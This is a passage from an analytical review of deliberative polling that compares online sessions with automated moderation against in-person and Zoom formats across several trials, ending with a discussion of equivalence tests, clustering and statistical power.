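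The evaluation also compared how much men and women spoke. In the 2012 poll, men averaged 996 words and women 689. In the online poll, men averaged 293 seconds of speech and women 302, after the researchers excluded three rooms with serious technical problems. In a similar online poll in Hong Kong, a 14 per cent gap in men's favour was not statistically significant. Near-equal speaking time is an achievement for a format without moderators, though older participants in Tokyo still spoke more than younger ones.

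None of these measures shows whether opinions changed by the same amount. The polls were also up to eight years apart and had different volunteers. The researchers acknowledge that they could not trace the results to particular features of the platform. People in Japan do seem to have found the automated discussions about as satisfactory as others had found moderated ones.

### America in One Room, 2019

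The best-known in-person poll of recent years is America in One Room, held in a Dallas hotel over a long weekend in September 2019. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 523 registered voters from its national panel, along with a control group of 844 (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). The participants discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13, and rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10.

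The researchers focused on 26 proposals that divided the parties sharply. A proposal qualified if at least 15 per cent of Republicans were at one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Democrats were at the other, and if most supporters of each party who had an opinion were on their own party's side. After the weekend, the average Republican and the average Democrat were significantly closer together on 20 of the 26. Some opinions shifted by around 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistributive ones. Opinions in the control group hardly changed.

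The researchers averaged each person's ratings of the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On this scale, participants moved left on four of the five subjects and right on the fifth, the economy.

Ten months later, the participants' scores had moved considerably back towards where they started, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the change in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does not matter if the purpose is to consult the public, because a consultation needs people's views while the arguments are fresh in their minds. That seems reasonable for a single decision, but anyone who uses the deliberated opinions as a standard a year later is comparing against views that many of the participants may no longer hold.

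In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points in the control group and, surprisingly, by 28.2 among the people who had deliberated. The researchers suggest that the weekend of deliberation led to a "civic awakening" in which people followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and came to think their own opinions were worth hearing.

However, the 24-point difference probably overstates the effect of the weekend. The researchers used the control group to build a model that predicted people's votes from their 2019 characteristics and attitudes, including their feelings about both candidates. The model also worked well for most of the deliberators. Its main errors were among people with scores between 3 and 5, slightly left of centre, who were more likely to choose Biden than it predicted. This suggests that some of the gap reflects differences between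 the groups before the weekend in Dallas. The researchers also showed that drop-out did not make the two groups less alike, but this does not mean they were alike at the start.

They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated that the leftward shift over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, or by 6 points among people who had started with scores between 3 and 5. Even these estimates are valid only if nothing unmeasured influenced both the shift and the vote, which random assignment to the weekend could not guarantee. So there is decent evidence of some effect on voting after a year, but its size is very uncertain.

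### Climate and energy online, 2021

Two years later, the same research team held a poll on climate and energy on the Stanford platform. NORC again supplied the participants, 962 in the deliberating sample and 661 in a control group. The two samples were separate draws from the same panel, and the researchers weighted them to make them comparable. Both groups answered the survey in early August and late September 2021, and again in October 2022. The deliberating sample discussed the issues in 104 small groups with automated moderation.

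Their answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. On many proposals, Republican support rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more. Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power plants. Most Republicans remained wary of phasing out oil and natural gas by 2050.

The researchers built a similar 0 to 10 score from the 27 most polarised questions, and answers to 22 of them changed significantly compared with the control group. The control group's overall score stayed roughly the same. Its members with extreme scores moved slightly towards the middle, which the researchers attributed to the usual tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme the second time.

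Participants also learned more about the climate than the controls, and they became more worried about it. Agreement with four statements about climate change rose most among those initially most sceptical about climate policy. People whose beliefs and worries changed most also tended to change their policy views most, as one would expect if they were responding to reasons. But all these changes happened between the same two surveys, so it is hard to tell which came first. Someone might decide to support a policy and then report more worry about the problem it addresses.

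In the follow-up just before the 2022 midterm elections, respondents said who should control Congress. Among people who called climate the most important issue for their vote, deliberators were 10 per cent more likely than controls to favour the Democrats, but among those who considered it unimportant, deliberators were 23 per cent less likely. The researchers found no such pattern for crime or the state of democracy, which the groups had not discussed, and concluded that deliberation had led people to connect their views on climate with their votes.

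This is suggestive, but people rated the importance of climate a year after the event, which may have influenced their ratings. If the discussions persuaded some moderate Republicans that climate matters a great deal, the deliberators with high ratings would include people whose counterparts in the control group still gave low ones. Deliberators and controls who gave the same rating would then no longer be similar people. A mediation analysis provided stronger evidence that deliberation had raised the importance people gave to climate, with five of six tests indicating that it had. The same kind of analysis found an effect on support for a Democratic Congress in only half of its tests.

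### Which comparisons between 2019 and 2021 are fair

The two polls have a lot in common, including the survey organisation, the 0 to 10 scale and most of the research team, so comparing them can look like a test of in-person against online deliberation.

| | Dallas, 2019 | Online, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Five policy areas | Climate and energy |
| Deliberators | 523 registered voters | 962 members of the public |
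| Control group | 844 | 661 |
| Moderation | Human | Automated |
| Average group size | About 13 | About 10 |
| Polarised questions | 26 | 27 |
| Headline result | Parties closer on 20 of 26 | Change relative to controls on 22 of 27 |
| Vote studied | Presidential election | Control of Congress |

The headline results measure different things, although they look almost identical. The Dallas figure is the number of questions on which the two parties moved closer together. The online figure is the number on which participants' average answer changed more than the control group's, which could happen without the parties converging. The researchers also used a looser definition of polarised questions in 2021, because only nine questions would have met both 2019 criteria.

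Even with identical measures, the control groups could not isolate the effect of format. As with the two foreign policy polls, the gap between the two effects partly reflects who took part, and here the subject and the year differed too. Subtracting the control group's change does not remove differences in how easily people change their minds about a particular subject in a particular year. Separating these influences would require an in-person poll on climate in 2021 with participants like those in the online poll, and nobody held one.

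These differences might favour either format. Online participants had up to five hours for one broad subject, while Dallas participants had a 90-minute small-group session and a plenary for each subject. But the Dallas participants spent a whole weekend together and stayed in the same small group, with meals and free time between sessions.

Comparing each poll with its own control group is fair, and both polls pass that test. Comparing the direction of change is also reasonable on the one subject they shared. Participants moved left on the environment in Dallas and on climate policy online, but the sizes of those shifts are not comparable because the questions were different. The polls also cannot show which format has more lasting effects. The 2020 follow-up measured whether policy opinions had lasted, while the published analysis of the 2022 follow-up concentrates on voting, and a presidential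 election is very different from a midterm.

Drop-out also complicates the results. Gelauff and colleagues count 1,262 people who had a place in at least one room in the 2021 poll, 300 more than the analysis covers. They explain that published samples are usually smaller because they include only people who completed both surveys, but they do not say how much of the gap this explains. If people who disliked the discussions were more likely to leave, the results would overstate how persuasive the event was. Weighting the samples by age or party would not necessarily correct this.

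### Meta's Community Forums

The largest polls on the platform were for Meta, which owns Facebook. In its first Community Forum, held in December 2022, more than 6,300 people in 32 countries deliberated in 19 languages on how to address bullying and harassment in the metaverse (shared virtual spaces). The forum showed that automated moderation could work at a scale where training human moderators would have been very difficult.

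The second forum, in October 2023, was about AI chatbots. According to the *Science and Technology* page of Stanford's CDDRL, the research centre that houses Fishkin's lab, 1,545 participants from samples in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated in 166 small groups, and each country had a separate control group. The questions included whether chatbots should use people's past conversations, whether they should seem human, and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them.

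Participants viewed AI more positively after deliberating, especially those who had known little about it. The attitudes of AI users and non-users also moved closer together. The announcement gives no figures for these changes and does not compare them with the control groups.

The typical participant seems to have had considerably less small-group discussion than was scheduled. In the platform's records, the total time spent in rooms divided by the number of people assigned to them gives an average of 2.4 hours in 2022, out of 5 scheduled, and 2.0 hours in 2023, out of 3.8. These hours exclude the plenary sessions. People who dropped out lower the averages, but probably not by much in 2023, when the number assigned to rooms was only slightly larger than the published sample.

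Participants in the second forum discussed AI on a platform that itself used AI, and the control groups presumably did not. Enjoying the automated moderator could make participants more favourable to AI, whatever arguments they heard. Comparing them with an ordinary control group cannot separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the discussion.

### Two groups as each other's controls

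Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) ran a Norwegian experiment, reported in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, on whether deliberation changes people's views about government use of AI. Participants considered its possible use in deciding where to settle refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme and granting parole. The project page, NORCE's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, lists the Stanford platform and a set of Norwegian online survey panels as the project's data sources.

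Gelauff and colleagues describe an experiment in which two groups deliberated on the platform, one about AI and the other about a different topic. Each group served as the control group for questions about the other's topic.

This design has two advantages over a control group that only fills in surveys. Everyone in both groups was willing to deliberate online, which removes the difference between people who accept such an invitation and people who don't. Both groups also used the same software, so any general effect of talking to strangers on an automated platform should cancel out. If the groups are similar in other ways, the remaining difference between them is the effect of discussing that particular topic and receiving information about it.

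Participants who learned about the three uses became more supportive of AI in those decisions overall. This agrees with the more positive views of AI after Meta's second forum and makes it less likely that those views came only from using the platform. But the Norwegian groups were small. The platform's records for Norway in June and November 2022, which also cover a discussion of climate, list only 224 participants in total.

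Like the climate poll, though, the Norwegian design doesn't compare online with in-person deliberation, because both of its groups met online. It can show that an online discussion about AI changed people's views about AI, and the climate poll is strong evidence that online deliberation can change views even on a polarised issue. Neither shows how far the same people would have moved if they had met in person. Answering that question requires randomly assigning people to a format, as teams in Finland and Nepal have since done.

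## Randomised trials of in-person against video deliberation

Researchers in Finland, Nepal and the United Kingdom have recently assigned people at random to deliberate online or in person. This solves the main problem with comparing the Dallas weekend and the online climate poll. The Finnish researchers have published the most detail. In their trial, opinions moved in the same direction in every format, but furthest in person.

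### Three formats in Finland

Finland's Citizens' Parliament met over two weekends in November 2023 to discuss four citizens' initiatives, which are proposals that the Finnish Parliament considers if they gather 50,000 signatures. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*) invited a random sample of 30,000 people, and 2,333 volunteered. From these they selected a group to match the population in sex, age, education, language and electoral district. The 671 people who took part matched it fairly well except in age. Among them, 39 per cent were between 18 and 34, compared with 24 per cent of Finns, and people over 65 were underrepresented.

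Each person attended for one weekend, and the organisers drew lots to decide the format:

- 200 people met in a Helsinki hotel, with human moderators.
- 234 people met on Zoom, with human moderators.
- 237 people met on the Stanford platform, with automated moderation.

The same moderators worked in the hotel and on Zoom, so comparing those two groups shows the effect of meeting in person. The Zoom and Stanford groups both met by video, so comparing them shows the effect of replacing the moderator with software. Neither comparison isolates a single difference, because the hotel group also ate together and stayed overnight, and the Stanford software also imposes a speaking queue and short turns.

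The organisers kept most other things the same. A week beforehand, everyone received a booklet with facts and arguments for and against each initiative. They discussed the initiatives in groups of about ten and wrote questions for three expert panels. Online participants used their own names and kept their cameras on. All participants received €200, and the organisers also paid for the hotel group's travel, rooms and meals. Moderators were instructed to step in only if the conversation dried up or if someone dominated it, stayed silent or was disrespectful.

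The researchers have not reported results for a control group. News about drugs or fuel prices could therefore explain part of the overall shift in opinion, although it should have affected all three formats equally. Participants answered three surveys before the weekend, and comparing them could show how much opinions drifted without discussion, but the published results give only one "before" figure for each question.

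### Opinion shifts by format

Participants rated their agreement with one statement about each initiative, from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). In short, the statements were:

- **Consumption rooms:** the law should allow a trial of rooms where people can use drugs.
- **Cannabis:** the law should allow people above an age limit to use, possess, grow, make and sell cannabis.
- **Fuel prices:** fuel must stay reasonably priced so that people can travel in whatever way suits them best.
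- **Diesel tax:** the state should abolish the special tax on diesel vehicles and turn diesel's existing tax subsidy into support for biofuels.

The full report gives averages for all participants combined, but Jäske (2024), a member of the research team, had presented the averages for each format in January 2024.

| Initiative | In person | Zoom | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption rooms | 5.7 → 6.7 (+1.0) | 5.4 → 5.9 (+0.5) | 5.5 → 6.2 (+0.7) |
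| Cannabis | 4.1 → 5.6 (+1.5) | 4.0 → 5.0 (+1.0) | 4.1 → 5.4 (+1.3) |
| Fuel prices | 7.0 → 5.2 (−1.8) | 7.3 → 5.9 (−1.4) | 7.5 → 7.1 (−0.4) |
| Diesel tax | 6.0 → 4.2 (−1.8) | 6.2 → 5.0 (−1.2) | 6.2 → 5.5 (−0.7) |

In every format, support rose for both drug initiatives and fell for both fuel initiatives. The in-person groups shifted most on all four. Their average shift, ignoring direction, was 1.5 points, compared with 1.0 on Zoom and 0.8 with automated moderation.

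The hotel and Zoom groups differed by 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points. Meeting in person seems to have added about half a point to the shift, whatever the subject.

The effect of replacing the moderator depended on the subject. On the drug initiatives, the automated groups moved slightly more than the Zoom groups, though rounding in the published averages could account for much of that difference. The automated groups moved one point less on fuel prices and half a point less on the diesel tax.

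One possible reason is that, as Jäske noted, fuel taxation was technical and harder to talk about than drug policy. The knowledge test results fit this explanation, since the share of correct answers rose by an average of 32 percentage points on the drug questions and 19 on the fuel questions. A human moderator may be able to keep a group talking about a dry subject even without explaining it. With only two subjects to compare, though, this is only a plausible guess.

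The automated groups may also have talked for less time. The records that Gelauff and colleagues published show 5.8 scheduled hours per person, but the time people spent in the platform's rooms averages only 3.5 hours across the 266 people in the platform's records, or 3.9 hours across the 237 in the Finnish report. If the automated groups voted to move on early from fuel taxes while human moderators kept their groups to the timetable, the automated groups would have heard fewer arguments.

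On the diesel tax, groups in all three formats started at about 6, mildly in favour. The automated groups ended at 5.5, still slightly in favour, and the hotel groups at 4.2, slightly against. A parliamentary committee that had paid for only one format would have received different advice depending on which it chose.

### Are the differences real?

Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* mentions "slight differences" in the degree of change but concludes that, overall, "the mode of deliberation did not affect the outcomes". This conclusion fits the direction of the shifts but is harder to reconcile with the result on fuel prices, where the in-person shift was more than four times the automated one.

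Jäske's figures came without significance tests because the analysis was unfinished, but a rough calculation is possible. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 3 points, which is a guess, the standard error of the difference between two formats would be about 0.3 points, or somewhat more because group members influence one another. The 1.4-point difference on fuel prices between the hotel and automated groups would be nearly five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. The half-point difference between the hotel and Zoom groups would be less than two standard errors on any one question. It recurs on all four questions, but the same people answered them, so the four results are not independent.

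The fuel-price result also warrants caution. Hardly anyone opposes reasonable prices and freedom of movement, so the statement is a loose measure of what people think about fuel tax. The researchers also combined several statements on each subject into an index from 1 to 4. Among all participants, the index moved from 2.7 to 2.8 on consumption rooms, from 2.4 to 2.7 on cannabis and from 3.4 to 3.2 on fuel. As a share of the scale, these shifts are smaller than those on the single statements, particularly for consumption rooms and fuel. Differences between formats might also be smaller on the index, but the published index results do not separate the formats.

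Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues list their hypotheses in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, another version of the same conference paper. One is that changes in opinion and knowledge would not differ between formats. This is difficult to confirm because a trial can miss a real difference.

### Learning and spread

The knowledge test had eight questions with four possible answers each. The share of correct answers rose from 30 to 54 per cent in the hotel, from 32 to 58 per cent on Zoom and from 31 to 51 per cent with automated moderation. (The Finnish report at one point describes the overall figures as the share of people who got every question right, but they match the average of the eight separate results.)

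The Finnish participants all deliberated over one weekend, and the Zoom groups gained slightly more knowledge than the hotel groups. Participants in the earlier online studies that spread their sessions over four weeks may therefore have learned less because of the timetable or the technology of the time, rather than because they were far apart.

However, the discussion format may have had little chance to affect the test scores, because the booklet contained the answers to six of the eight questions. Grönlund and colleagues found an average rise of 29 percentage points on those six and 13 points on the other two. Participants must have learned the other two answers from the experts, one another or their own reading, so those questions would be a better test of the formats. The researchers report results on them only for all participants together.

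Factual learning also can't explain why opinions moved furthest in person. The Zoom groups learned at least as much as the hotel groups, but their opinions moved about half a point less on every initiative. The larger shift in person probably came from something a factual quiz does not measure, such as conversations over dinner or more trust in the other members of the group.

Herne and Grönlund report that opinions became less polarised in all three formats, but they give no figures. The combined results by age are more mixed. The gap between the youngest and oldest participants shrank from 2.6 points to 1.2 on consumption rooms, because the oldest moved a long way towards the young, and from 2.7 to 2.0 on cannabis. But it grew from 0.6 to 1.6 on fuel prices and from 0.2 to 1.5 on the diesel tax, because the youngest participants' support for each proposal fell by 1.4 points while the oldest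 hardly changed their minds. Deliberation therefore did not bring the age groups closer together on every subject, though opinions could still have converged within each group.

### What participants thought of the automated moderator

Participants in the hotel were much more likely to be very satisfied with the event (70 per cent) than those on Zoom (46 per cent) or on the Stanford platform, which used automated moderation (39 per cent). The share who were very or fairly satisfied was similar in the hotel (95 per cent) and on Zoom (93 per cent), but lower on the Stanford platform (83 per cent).

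Participants also rated their discussions in more detail. Jäske reported that people in the automated groups gave the lowest ratings for:

- feeling that others had listened to them
- daring to say what they really thought
- having an important role in the discussion
- the fairness of the moderation
- how well people gave reasons for their opinions.

The differences between Zoom and the hotel were smaller. Even the lowest ratings were high. Across all formats, the averages were 9.1 out of 10 for being listened to, 8.7 for fair moderation and 8.0 for other people giving reasons.

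The low rating for fairness is surprising because the software applies the same rules to everyone. In the Tokyo poll on the same platform, men and women spoke for almost equal amounts of time. Participants may judge fairness by more than how long each person speaks. According to Jäske, the human moderators in Finland had a lot of work encouraging quiet people and restraining loud ones. People who see a moderator doing this may feel better treated than people who wait in a queue.

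The organisers' early public statements were more positive than these results. In Lovio's article *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, Kimmo Grönlund says that the discussion environment does not seem to have much effect on opinions or on participants' experience. The later report found that satisfaction differed significantly between formats and concluded that the format affected how constructive and respectful the discussions were. Kaisa Herne argues in Lovio's article that automated discussion is considerably cheaper, which could justify somewhat less satisfied participants, but the article doesn't give the size of the saving.

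The same team's later study, *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues* (Backström, Grönlund and colleagues), compares the three formats on participants' attitudes to democracy, political trust, sense that they can influence politics, and ability to see things from another person's point of view. The conference abstract gives no results. One related finding in the main report is that the hotel participants reported a greater improvement in their understanding of other people's perspectives than the online participants did. This is people's own judgment after an enjoyable weekend, so it is weaker evidence than a change between surveys taken before and after the event.

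### Nepal: voices without video

In Finland, online participants could test the software in advance and get help with technical problems. In May 2025, Mirko Reul, Hritika Rana, Pramod KC, Lodewijk Gelauff and Sonja Vogt ran a trial in Nepal to test whether the results would hold where technology was a bigger obstacle. Participants discussed agricultural policy either in person or on the Stanford platform. Gelauff and colleagues summarise the trial in their account of the platform.

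The online groups used sound only, so the trial compares in-person deliberation with voice calls, not video. In that respect it resembles the 2003 foreign policy polls more than the Finnish trial. Sound works on a much weaker connection than video, but participants cannot see who is nodding or frowning. The final stage of the session, in which groups on the platform usually write questions for experts, also differed from the standard version.

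Discussion took place in a single 90-minute session, much shorter than in Finland. The platform's records list 268 participants, who spent an average of about 70 minutes in their rooms, so most people who got into a room seem to have stayed for most of the session. The records don't show how many people technical problems kept from joining at all, because they include only those the software had assigned to a room.

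Gelauff and colleagues write that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" in Nepal. If so, the similarity between formats does not depend on video or good equipment. But their summary omits the exceptions and how far opinions moved in each format. The size of the shifts matters as well as their direction, because the "similar" shifts in Finland included one that was more than four times as large in person as on the platform.

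### Nesta's workshops on AI in public services

Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, ran the third trial between July and November 2025. Of the three trials, it comes closest to isolating the effect of location, because the in-person and online participants used the same software. *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes 36 workshops on the use of AI in public services, with 280 participants. Half the workshops took place in Newcastle, Birmingham and London, and half took place online. Every workshop lasted three and a half hours and followed the same script, with facilitators from the same core team.

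Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes an earlier pilot of this kind of workshop, with 144 people in 18 sessions, some online and some in person, in May and June of the same year. Participants first learned about the general benefits and risks of AI. The facilitators then introduced Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes. The groups discussed its benefits and risks, heard what its developers were doing about the risks and chose the safeguards they wanted most. Human oversight was the most popular safeguard, chosen by 85 per cent. At the end, 60 per cent felt positive about the tool and 18 per cent felt negative.

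In the pilot, people who met in person also had tablets and laptops for reading material and answering questions. If the later workshops worked the same way, the in-person format was more digital than an ordinary citizens' meeting. Participants would have learned much of what they did from prepared material that was identical in both formats, so the setting would have made less difference.

### Nesta's results

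Attitudes moved by an average of 0.39 points on scales from 1 to 5, with no significant difference between formats. In-person participants enjoyed their workshops more, rating them 9.26 out of 10 on average compared with 8.75 online, a significant difference (p = 0.007). Nesta found no significant difference in ratings of the quality of the discussion or the effectiveness of the process. The average rating for quality was 4.76 out of 5, which Nesta acknowledges left little room for the formats to differ.

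The statistical model took account of the fact that people in the same workshop influence one another. In simplified form, it was

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{online}_j + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the score of participant $i$ in workshop $j$, $\text{online}_j$ is 1 for an online workshop and 0 for one in person, and $u_j$ is whatever everyone in that workshop had in common, such as a lively group or a tired facilitator. The effect of format is $\beta_1$. Nesta then checked whether including $\beta_1$ made the model fit the data significantly better. Without $u_j$, the model would treat 280 people as 280 independent pieces of evidence about format, when in reality there were only 18 workshops of each kind.

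The figure of 0.39 averages five measures: comfort with AI in the public sector, its perceived benefit to society, trust in it, knowledge of it, and a sense of being able to influence decisions about it. This average may overstate how much opinions about AI itself changed, because people are likely to feel more knowledgeable after any workshop that teaches them about a subject, and more influential after any workshop that asks for their views. For example, if comfort, perceived benefit and trust each rose by 0.2 points, while knowledge and influence each rose by 0.7, the average would be 0.4, twice the change in opinions about AI. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so the trial cannot show whether they learned more facts in one format than in the other.

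Nesta randomly assigned participants to workshops, but its account does not say whether each person could have been assigned to either format. People can join an online workshop from anywhere in the country, but few would travel from Cornwall to Newcastle for an afternoon, so Nesta may have recruited separately for the two formats. If it did, and randomised only within each format, the trial would have the same weakness as the foreign policy polls.

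Nesta argues that because the trial could detect a half-point difference in enjoyment, any difference it missed elsewhere is probably smaller. This does not follow, because enjoyment and attitudes are measured on different scales and vary by different amounts from person to person. Nesta acknowledges that its data cannot prove the two formats are identical, and that the results may not apply to ordinary video-conferencing tools. It still recommends meeting in person for sensitive subjects, for people with particular access needs, and where organisers need to build trust with participants.

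### The trials side by side

In the Finnish and British trials, people clearly preferred meeting in person, even though nearly everyone was happy with the online version. Opinions shifted more in person than online in the Finnish trial, but there was no significant difference between formats in the British trial. Differences in topic or length might explain this. The Finnish in-person group spent a weekend together at a hotel, while the British participants had an afternoon's worth of discussion in either format. Both teams reported changes in average opinion, which cannot show whether people swapped positions with one another more in one format than in the other.

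People with a stake in the software worked on all three trials. Nesta owns Zeitgeist, the platform its workshops used, and ends its account by inviting organisations that commission deliberations to get in touch. Gelauff helped to develop the Stanford platform and is one of the Nepal trial's researchers. James Fishkin and Alice Siu, who worked on the platform's early evaluation, were on the Finnish team. Outside replications would therefore be useful, although the Finnish team did publish unfavourable results for the automated moderator.

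None of the main results has yet passed peer review. In October 2026, Gelauff and colleagues described the Finnish and Nepali studies as under review, and Nesta published its findings on its own website.

| | Finland, 2023 | Nepal, 2025 | United Kingdom, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Random assignment to a hotel, Zoom with human moderators, or the Stanford platform | Random assignment to in-person discussion or the Stanford platform, with sound only | Random assignment to workshops, 18 in person and 18 online |
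| Sample | 671 | 268 on the platform | 280 |
| Hours | One weekend, with 5.8 scheduled hours of discussion on the platform | 1.5 on the platform | 3.5 |
| Opinion change | Average shift on a 0–10 scale of 1.5 in person, 1.0 on Zoom and 0.8 automated | Finnish findings "mostly hold" | +0.39 on a 1–5 scale overall, with no significant difference |
| Knowledge gain | 24 points in person, 26 on Zoom and 20 automated | Not in Gelauff and colleagues' summary | Self-rated only, as part of the attitude score |
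| Participant experience | Very satisfied: 70% in person, 46% on Zoom and 39% automated | Not in the summary | Enjoyment of 9.26 in person and 8.75 online |

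## What a finding of no difference can show

Herne and Grönlund concluded that format did not affect the outcomes of the Finnish trial, and Nesta found no significant difference between online and in-person workshops in how far attitudes moved. But a significance test can't show that two formats have the same effect. It measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. When that probability is more than 5 per cent, researchers usually call the gap "not significant". This can happen because the formats have the same effect or because the study has too few participants to detect a difference.

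A non-significant result can leave a large difference possible, as another of Nesta's comparisons shows. *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* describes 18 workshops about Magic Notes, a tool that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Afterwards, 83 per cent of participants from the general public felt positive about the tool, compared with 75 per cent of those receiving social care. Nesta found no statistically significant differences between the two groups' answers. But only 36 participants were receiving care, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) is wide. By a simple calculation, people receiving care could be from 24 percentage points less positive than the public to 8 points more positive.

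### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two things are alike. Researchers first choose a margin, $\delta$, which is the smallest difference that would matter to them. The hypothesis they try to reject is that the true difference, $\Delta$, is at least that large:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

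*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which Schuirmann published in 1987. It uses two tests to rule out a difference of $\delta$ or more in either direction. Equivalently, researchers can check whether the whole confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. A test at the 5 per cent level uses the 90 per cent interval because each of the two tests has its own 5 per cent error rate, as explained in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice.

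Suppose the smallest difference that matters is 0.10 points on a 1-to-5 scale, which is about a quarter of the average shift in Nesta's workshops. The table shows four imaginary trials.

| Trial | Estimated difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.09 | Equivalent |
| B | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.16 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |
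| C | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.09 | Different, but by too little to matter |
| D | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.32 | Different |

Trials A and B found the same tiny difference, which was not statistically significant in either trial, but only A had enough data to rule out a difference large enough to matter. Trial C found a statistically significant difference but still passes the equivalence test.

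Researchers need to justify the margin before they see the data, or they could widen it until the interval fits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as judges, took its margins from the data, so it calls them "exclusion bounds" and does not claim equivalence. One effect was −0.088 standard deviations and not significant, but the data ruled out effects of more than 0.174 in either direction. Nesta and the Finnish team could still calculate bounds like this for their trials.

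The right margin depends on how people will use the results. A parliamentary committee might want a margin small enough that changing the format could not turn mild support for a proposal into mild opposition, as happened with the diesel tax in Finland. The test should also cover differences in both directions, because a larger shift in opinion isn't necessarily a better one.

### People in the same group are not independent

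Because members of a group influence one another, a trial provides less evidence than its number of participants suggests. The usual correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}}$$

where $n$ is the number of participants, $m$ is the number in each group, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If the ICC is 0, each person counts fully. If it is 1, all members of a group give the same answer, and the effective sample is just the number of groups.

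Groups can also differ before anyone speaks, for instance when latecomers to the Stanford platform end up in the same rooms.

Accounting for clustering can overturn a finding of equivalence. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of AI models, the researchers set an equivalence margin of 0.4 standard deviations in advance. When they counted each result separately, one interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139, inside that margin. Once they treated results from the same cluster of prompts as related, they could say only that they had found no significant effect.

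### How large a difference could Nesta have missed?

Nesta's 36 workshops seem to have been two pilots of 18 workshops each, one on Magic Notes and one on the consultation tool Consult. Nesta describes the two pilots as a series of 36 workshops with 281 people, which is the sum of the 137 and 144 participants in the separate reports, although the dates and cities don't quite match its account of the trial. If so, participants discussed two different tools, which could add to the variation between workshops. However, the share of people who trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly rose by almost the same amount in both pilots, 12 percentage points for Magic Notes and 11 for Consult.

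Nesta allowed for clustering in its statistical model, but its account of the trial gives no ICC, standard deviation or confidence interval for the attitude shifts. The following calculation therefore assumes an ICC of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.8 points for individual changes in attitude.

1. With 280 people in 36 workshops, the average group had 7.8 members.
2. The effective sample is 280 / (1 + 6.8 × 0.05), or about 209 people, with half in each format.
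3. The standard error of the difference between formats is $\sqrt{4/209}$, or 0.138 standard deviations.
4. To have an 80 per cent chance of producing a significant result, a true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. (It has to exceed the significance threshold of 1.96 by another 0.84.) That is 0.39 standard deviations.
5. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.31 points on the attitude scale.

The average shift across all the workshops was only 0.39 points. Even if attitudes had moved by 0.55 points in person and 0.24 online, the trial would have missed the difference about one time in five.

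The answer depends on the assumptions, especially the standard deviation. The assumed value of 0.8 may be too high, because Nesta's attitude score averages five measures and averages usually vary less than single answers.

| ICC | Effective sample | Detectable difference, if the standard deviation is 0.8 | Detectable difference, if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 0.27 points | 0.17 points |
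| 0.02 | 247 | 0.29 points | 0.18 points |
| 0.05 | 209 | 0.31 points | 0.19 points |
| 0.10 | 167 | 0.35 points | 0.22 points |

Even with the lower standard deviation, the trial could reliably detect only differences of more than two-fifths of the whole shift.

An equivalence test would probably not have helped much either. Under the original assumptions, the 90 per cent confidence interval extends 0.18 points on either side of the estimate. Even if Nesta had found exactly the same shift in both formats, it could have claimed equivalence only with a margin of nearly half the average shift.

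### Does the enjoyment gap show that the trial was sensitive enough?

Even if Nesta were right that any difference it missed was smaller than the half-point gap in enjoyment, people could still have moved three times as far in one format as in the other, because half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is more than the entire attitude shift.

Half a point is 5 per cent of the range of the 0 to 10 enjoyment scale. The equivalent on the attitude scale is 0.2 points, and under the original assumptions the trial had only about a 44 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

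The enjoyment result was itself close to the limit of what the trial could detect. A gap of 0.51 points with a p-value of 0.007 implies a standard error of about 0.19, so the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.53 points (2.8 standard errors). If the true gap was 0.51, an identical trial would fail to detect it nearly a quarter of the time.

Nesta's *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* reports a second experiment in the same workshops, which gives a similar figure. Sessions with a live expert scored 0.20 points higher for enjoyment (p = 0.27), which implies a standard error of 0.18. Nesta acknowledges that the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. The same caution should apply to the comparison of formats, which used the same people and the same kind of model.

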